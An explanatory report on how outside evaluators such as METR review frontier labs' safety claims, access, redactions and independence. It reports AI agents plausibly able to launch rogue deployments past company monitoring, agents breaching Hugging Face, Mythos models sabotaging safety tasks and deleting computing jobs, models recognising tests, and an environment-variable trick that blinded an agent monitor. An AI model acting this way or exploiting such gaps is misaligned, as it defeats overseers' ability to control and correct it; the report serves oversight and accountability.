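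Even a complete disclosure must be checked for accuracy. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which concerns disclosures about training data, argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate misleading claims. It recommends that governments not require unverifiable disclosures unless they also create a way to verify them. The same difficulty applies to safety tests, because a false or incomplete account of them may look plausible to a non-specialist.

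Behavioural tests also cannot establish some safety claims, however fully a lab reports the tests. *Position* (2026) argues that these include claims that a model has no hidden objectives or shows no early signs of being able to escape control. It points out that California's SB 53, which requires transparency reports, assumes developers can assess such properties well enough for the reports to be meaningful.

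If Anthropic published all 4,100 transcripts from its September audit, outsiders could check the judge's scores and look for serious cases it missed, which would be an improvement. But they still could not tell whether the company had left out other investigations, or whether the transcripts came from the model it sells. To find out, someone would have to examine the company's records.

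## What have outside reviewers found when they checked?

Outside reviewers have examined some of Anthropic's private records since 2025, and in 2026 METR also studied private material from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The reviewers have mostly agreed that catastrophic risk from the models they studied was low, but they have been more critical of the companies' evidence and arguments for that conclusion.

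A lab that wrongly judges a model safe may have to add safeguards or withdraw it. If the model is safe but the lab's argument for its safety is weak, the lab can leave it on sale, but it needs to strengthen that argument before applying it to a more capable model.

METR has published many of these checks, and its running list of work, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For OpenAI, the list includes a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol and a review of safety experiments on gpt-oss, a downloadable model. The list has no review of a Google model or risk report. Outsiders therefore know much more about how sound Anthropic's arguments are than about how sound its competitors' arguments are.

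The first of the five was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR unredacted drafts of its argument. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but METR was much less satisfied two months later.

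### A sound conclusion from a weak survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material for its review, which came out on 8 May.

METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and advised Anthropic to improve all three. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. Its summary does not say how many people responded.

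Small samples leave a lot of room for error. Suppose a lab asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace one of their colleagues, and all 20 say no. The lab can then be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 14 per cent of all its researchers would say yes. If it asks 200 and all say no, the limit falls to about 1.5 per cent. But more answers would not fix a poorly chosen question. All 200 might truthfully say that the model can't replace a colleague, even if it has doubled the speed of their work.

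METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR considered this a significant issue, though a single answer rarely changes a survey's result. Readers who have only a lab's summary of its survey usually can't catch such a mistake.

METR's more important objection was to the overall argument. It thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could contribute to a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, even before it could fully automate that research. By the autumn, that possibility had become the main subject of METR's work at Anthropic.

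METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not carry out research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. If METR had had only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed.

Some of that evidence came from months of uneventful public use, which a lab can't have when it decides whether to release a model. METR's agreement in May is good evidence that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but it does not make the original argument any stronger.

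METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote an updated review that covered the anticipated changes. It published both reviews and recommended the original, which assessed the report as first received. Without the original, later readers might see only the improved argument and a milder verdict.

Later that month, Anthropic skipped the staff survey for Opus 4.8 and gave most weight to employees' everyday experience with the model. This avoided the February survey's flaws, but the evidence still came from Anthropic's own staff and was even less structured.

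### One investigation, four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a rogue deployment outside the company's control, and whether that deployment could withstand the company's security and monitoring. The evaluators started from this question rather than from a claim by a company.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR combined this with system cards, other published research and its own tests. It wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company which confidential details could be made public. It then wrote the joint public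 report, which the companies had no right to veto.

METR sorted the evidence by means (which harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It judged that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. METR also lists exercises in which outside testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's oversight of their own agents.

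This finding is less comforting than "catastrophic risk is low", but the two are compatible, because a small rogue deployment may do little harm if the company can find it and shut it down. Safety then depends on the company's ability to do that, and OpenAI took a week to learn of its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July.

METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies in its report. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main judgement. The report is therefore useful to a government that wants to know about the industry, but a customer choosing between two of the companies can't tell from it which had the stronger safeguards.

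### One report in two versions

Anthropic's August risk report had a public version and a fuller private one, which METR could read. The two versions gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the pace of progress doubling.

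Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public wording with the private version. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

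| Source | How much faster? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's August report, private version | Just under 2, probably an overestimate, though more than 2 was plausible |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's own assessment for October | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

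These figures don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR's October figure compares recent progress with earlier progress.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. If a lab's best estimate is 1.97 and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is a 44 per cent chance that the true figure is 2 or more. Anthropic's belief that it had probably overestimated would reduce that chance, but a reader of the public version could not have known that the question was open.

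In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

METR had recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence that would give earlier notice of progress. The August report included such indicators, perhaps partly because of that recommendation, but the figures METR needed for its calculation were in the private version.

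### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

METR published its review of the August report alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

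Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for models it had not released. For this study, METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to those models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and performance on those may not carry over to open-ended work.

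The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In its main analysis, METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about task difficulty. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, some of which would imply almost no acceleration. METR thought most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

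*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that the scores understate the models' abilities.

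*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9 once METR included recent internal models. These private scores strengthen the case for a lasting change. They make it less likely that Mythos Preview was a single jump while progress otherwise continued at its old pace, which a reader could still argue from the public models alone.

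### What the public could not see

METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public saw the weaker part of METR's case. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since an account of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to any competitor.

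According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. This leaves some important findings with little public support. For example, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. An outside researcher challenging this finding would want to know which bottlenecks METR considered, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

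METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders still have no verified figure for that division.

Anthropic did not dispute the main result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish decides how a new model affects Anthropic's risk assessment, so his agreement carries more weight than a spokesperson's. But he was commenting on METR's findings, not deciding that the company had crossed its threshold.

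### Faster staff and faster progress

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, much as it had the February survey.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how both numbers could be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study and was giving a personal view. In this model, AI capabilities improve through more computing power for training and better algorithms. Suppose algorithms contribute *a* to the yearly rate of progress and computing power contributes *c*. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, the total rate doubles only when the contribution from algorithms rises to 2(*a* + *c*) − *c*, or 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times its old level.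 If *c* is between half of *a* and equal to *a*, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so faster work does not speed up discoveries by the same amount. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a pace 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. This estimate is close to the staff's figure of 12, although Cotra stresses that it is very uncertain.

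The calculation shows why a lab shouldn't use a survey of personal productivity as a direct measure of progress. But it does little to confirm METR's estimate, because different assumptions about experiments would give a quite different answer.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Cotra thinks so. As Cotra describes it, the July policy requires both that the pace of progress double and that the speedup plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other resources.

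METR's study tentatively supports both conditions. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current increase, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the effects simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one if the overall pace had doubled, and to 2.6 times if it had tripled. Whether Anthropic has crossed the line could therefore depend on whether the company counts all the acceleration or only the part caused by AI.

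METR used average progress over 19 months as its baseline for recent progress, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly during part of those months, METR's ratio would overstate how close the company is to the threshold.

Cotra also reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That wording is closer to METR's view than to Anthropic's public wording in August. The filing came out a few days before METR's study, so it may reflect Anthropic's own analysis, the outside work or later progress. METR reviewed the models of mid-July, and a November statement that the company was close to the threshold does not show whether it had already met it in the summer.

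### When testers agreed with the lab

Outside tests before a release are much shorter than METR's autumn study, and their results have generally matched Anthropic's conclusions about its models' research ability. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 remained well below the level of its human engineers and that the model's abilities followed the expected trend. It added that METR's testing was consistent with this.

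METR found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. It saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and information to focus on. These examples show why high benchmark scores do not make a model a good researcher. But METR's tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the results did not confirm that the advance was on-trend. They were also consistent with a model somewhat stronger than Anthropic believed.

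Anthropic made a similar claim for Mythos 5.1 in September, rating the risk from automated research as low because it judged the model to be well below its human researchers and expected it to speed up research in line with current trends. Anthropic again reported that METR's findings were consistent with its assessment.

METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also considered trends from earlier models. METR had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic let METR read the model's reasoning during these tests.

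METR's agreement adds expert judgement and some new tests, but it is not fully independent evidence. If Anthropic's benchmark scores were all too low, METR's assessment would probably be too low as well. METR's own tests might reveal such an error if it were large, though 10 days is a short time to find one.

METR found in its November study that Anthropic's pace of progress had probably doubled since October 2025. Mythos 5.1 could fit that faster trend and still be evidence that the company was close to its threshold. The September assessment and the November study therefore don't contradict each other, but a customer who read only the assessment could easily have missed the faster pace.

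METR's questions became more direct with Opus 5.5. METR (2026) asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR said it did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or assess the model's alignment. A statement that METR tested a model before release therefore does not show that anyone outside the company tested its behaviour.

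After a short test of Mythos 5.2, METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It recorded these observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after its longer study had come out. It referred readers to that study for a broader view based on much more internal information.

### What a government institute found

The UK AI Security Institute has produced both a supporting and a conflicting result. In one test before the release of Opus 4.8, it measured whether the model could tell real deployment data from artificial copies. Opus 4.8 scored 79 per cent, up from 68 per cent for Opus 4.7. If half the examples were real, guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the advantage over guessing grew from 18 to 29 percentage points, an increase of about 60 per cent.

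This supported Anthropic's own finding that Opus 4.8 could often recognise a test. The agreement is informative because Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate an unfavourable result. The result also gave customers reason to be cautious about the good behaviour Anthropic reported elsewhere in the card.

The conflicting result was the sevenfold increase in Mythos 5's tendency to compromise safety research tasks, which Anthropic reported in its card but left out of the executive summary when it released the model. METR had mainly criticised the reasoning behind Anthropic's conclusions, whereas this finding raised doubts about Anthropic's description of the model. One bad result on one kind of task does not prove that the overall description was wrong, but Mythos 5 later took nearly all the unsanctioned actions that the institute recorded in its hacking exercise. If Anthropic had investigated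 the earlier result further, it might have learned sooner that the model was unusually willing to break rules.

### Do companies change anything in response?

An outside finding can improve safety only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies do. The researchers collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

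The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

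The study found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. It documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

These figures probably understate how often companies fix problems. A lab may correct a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found it. It may also have known about the problem already. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 significant findings, or 43 per cent of the total, would still have had no adequate response. Nobody outside the companies can say whether half is too high or too low, so the study is stronger evidence about accountability than about safety.

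Even a public response may be hard to confirm. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws in its internal monitoring that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified the repairs. The Belfer study counts a company as having responded if it documents a specific fix, whether or not the fix works.

The study's definition also excludes much of what METR's reviews are meant to achieve. METR's criticism of the February report concerned a survey and an argument, so the natural response was to collect better evidence and rewrite the argument. Doing that changes neither the model nor its safeguards, but it is still worthwhile because Anthropic was using the report to support later releases.

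Some corrections concern only how a lab reports an outsider's work. The model welfare section of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card includes findings from Eleos AI Research, and Anthropic amended the card to match the latest version of Eleos's report. The amendment did not affect the decision to release the model.

Anthropic has also corrected its own earlier conclusions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating became less favourable in two of the risk report's four categories. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low after the incidents in hacking exercises. The other category was known chemical and biological weapons. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic downgraded its February verdict after discovering that the filters had been off.

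In both cases, Anthropic changed its rating after learning what its systems had done. On automated research, METR had criticised Anthropic's argument but agreed with the low rating, so Anthropic had no clear reason to change it. Anthropic kept the rating at low in August, though ai.rud.is noticed that it expressed the conclusion with less conviction. The remaining dispute was over the early warning threshold, which Anthropic itself interprets.

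## What access and independence do outside evaluators need?

An outside evaluator can check only what the lab allows it to see. METR could work out how close Anthropic was to its own threshold because Anthropic let it read the private version of the August risk report. An evaluator's ties to the lab also affect whether the public should believe its verdict.

### What each kind of access can check

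Most outside evaluators access a model through an interface that lets them send prompts and read the answers. They can measure what the model can do, how readily it refuses harmful requests, and how it behaves in scenarios they design. Once a model is publicly available, they may not need the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 in partnership with developers and the other three, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement.

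Tests of this kind can't show how a lab uses a model internally or whether the lab's monitoring works, and they are less informative when the model recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. With that access, an outsider could repeat Anthropic's experiment, which suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, instead of relying on the company's account.

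A lab can also share private documents with evaluators. For the 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Reviewers with this material can look for gaps in the lab's argument and compare its public claims with its private ones. But if they can't search the company's systems themselves, they may not notice that a damaging document is missing.

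An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with access close to an employee's. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws this exposed. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the finished model would not have revealed it, and reading a description of how the monitor was supposed to work probably wouldn't have either.

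| Access | What an evaluator can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Abilities, refusals and behaviour in test scenarios | The model may recognise the test, and the lab's internal practices stay hidden |
| Private documents and interviews | Whether the evidence supports the lab's argument, and whether its public and private accounts agree | The lab may leave something out |
| Embedded evaluation | Whether monitoring, permissions and other safeguards work in practice | A small team can't look everywhere, and the lab may restrict what it publishes |

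### Why the final checkpoint comes too late

Apollo Research argues that testing only the final checkpoint comes too late, and that outsiders should also review training runs. Anthropic's decision to restart part of Mythos Preview's training supports this, because it dealt with a problem that a tester of the finished model would probably have missed. By the time a final checkpoint exists, staff may already have been using earlier versions on the company's systems for weeks.

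Under Apollo's proposal, an independent evaluator would inspect sensitive training material and publish only a conclusion, so the public would learn whether the developer's claim held up without competitors learning how it trains its models. Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could, but thinks that understanding how models come to scheme (secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend) takes additional skills that are not central to building products. An evaluator could develop those skills by working with several developers, though this depends on outside reviews of training becoming normal practice. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from demand for these reviews, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the work.

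Testing the final checkpoint can also be too early. UK AISI has argued for testing throughout a model's life, including when a developer connects it to web search, lets it handle longer inputs or allows customers to train it further. Any of these changes could make an earlier result out of date, even if the developer doesn't release a new model.

### What an embedded evaluator should be able to do

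Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators start with three areas of risk from a lab's own use of AI: how it monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned throughout their development and use. Evaluators would check whether the monitoring covers the activity that matters, reliably flags harmful behaviour, and gets those flags to someone who will act on them. Anthropic's monitoring failed at that last step when Mythos Preview deleted computing jobs.

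Outside evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They should also be able to request anything else they need, and a developer that refuses should explain why. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluation to be continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. They accept periodic visits only as a stopgap.

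Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, covering their evidence, the limits of their work and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. A senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The developer would then publish its plans for carrying out the recommendations it accepted. As the practice matures, evaluators should also be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

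A quarterly report would still come too late for many releases. Anthropic released at least four models between 28 May and 24 July, so an evaluator reporting every three months could have published nothing in that time. Continuous access helps only if evaluators can also warn of problems between reports.

The early assessments were much more limited. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

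### The terms Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the team's six evaluators also received company equipment and workspace (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

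Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. How much this matters depends on what the company can treat as sensitive.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's autumn study of research speed. Under its policy of 14 October, METR could disclose any redactions and say whether they mattered to its findings. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

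The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for outside evaluation, would give labs less freedom to redact. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, and would put a time limit on the redaction process. A right to redact "any non-public information" is much broader, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. METR's policy prevents a lab from hiding that something is missing, but readers still don't get the evidence.

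Deeper access may leave the public with a smaller share of the evidence. In the spring study of four companies, METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. In the autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The studies addressed different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an evaluator who sees more of how a lab works will also see more that the lab wants to keep from competitors.

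Some agreements could restrict publication more severely through exit clauses, which Charnock and colleagues mention as a way for a developer to withdraw from an assessment before publication. Their own recommendations leave editorial control with the evaluator. Suppose that ten of every 100 assessments find a serious problem and developers withdraw from half of those ten. The public would see 95 reports, five of them describing a serious problem, and would estimate the rate at about 5 per cent instead of 10. Announcing each assessment when it starts would at least let readers see how many never produced a report.

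### What other labs have arranged

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic's Dario Amodei in committing to give independent evaluators employee-like access. In October, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment. They found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise lasted longer than the Hugging Face investigation, but it was still a one-off with two people.

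Other companies have offered less. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded evaluation, and the Forum's letter also cites a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. METR lists no embedded assessment at any of these three companies, although Google took part in the spring study. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have similar qualifications, so their embedded evaluators depend on commitments beyond those policies.

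### When staff talk to evaluators

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to speak frankly. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

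The dispute over the dismissals is partly about contact with METR. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly right. An employee might have good reason to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something company rules did not allow. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the researchers shared and what instructions they had.

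The dismissals could make evaluation harder whichever account is correct. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If other staff now avoid difficult conversations with evaluators, formal access to the company's systems will be less useful. The Forum asks labs to allow candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, but its condition against retaliation protects evaluators and does not mention employees. A lab could reduce the risk that staff stay silent by agreeing with the evaluator in advance what staff may discuss, and by telling staff in writing.

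### An evaluator that is also a business partner

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, raises more obvious questions about independence. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Faculty's staff will attack models to find weaknesses, assess alignment and test safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

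Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, enough to plan several ambitious projects. A lab can therefore pay for far more evaluation than donors currently do, and the shortage of evaluators is a good reason to accept some lab funding.

The difficulty is that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest deployer of Claude Code. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help businesses move from small AI trials to full use. Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault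 in Claude, the finding could damage a product that their colleagues recommend to clients.

The Forum published its letter on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Its first condition rules out evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with the lab, which would seem to exclude Accenture. Anthropic set out a different standard in October, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could survive without Anthropic and still have a strong interest in pleasing it.

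Anthropic argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. That is plausible, and this experience would complement METR's focus on loss of control. Accenture's work could help Anthropic find faults it wants to fix. But a clean report from Accenture should give outsiders less assurance than one from an evaluator with no product to sell, unless Accenture publishes enough evidence for others to check its findings.

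### How independent is METR?

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. However, it uses significant amounts of free model access from the labs for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Losing this access would be inconvenient, but METR would lose much less than a firm whose income came from the lab.

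METR's personal ties are harder to avoid. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that critics had singled out people at METR for their closeness to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has helped draw attention to AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

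METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, which answers the charge that an investigator was married to a sitting OpenAI board member at the time. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community had always been small, and that people from frontier labs were well suited to evaluating models. The timing doesn't resolve the wider concern that people may find it hard to criticise their friends or possible future employers.

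METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Gyges credits METR with candour but thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.

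Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors after a bad report, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. METR has previously written, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

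METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report, which is evidence that METR does not simply approve what the company does. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. This shows that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but it does not show how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

| Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No other significant business with the lab | No payment, but free model use | Joint business group and largest Claude Code deployment |
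| Narrow limits on redaction | Right to disclose redactions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the autumn study | Details still open in September |
| Secure funding, even after criticism | Donors pay, but Anthropic can end access | Anthropic pays |
| Access equal to that of senior risk assessors | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Comparable to an employee's |

The Forum also wants labs to use several evaluators with different expertise and to let them disagree in public. Using several evaluators is useful because one with close friends at the lab and one with a large contract there are less likely to share a bias. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, METR and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

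### Access is not evidence

An evaluator can have access to every internal system and still learn little that settles a safety question. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and asks how evaluators can turn their new access into useful results. This was difficult in METR's autumn study, where much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

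In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims. Labs' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, proposing hypotheses, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

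Cotra sees three advantages in publication. Labs could copy one another's safety methods, which they often can't discuss privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to choose a friendly one. Cotra works at METR and concedes that its Hugging Face report was not fully transparent, since METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

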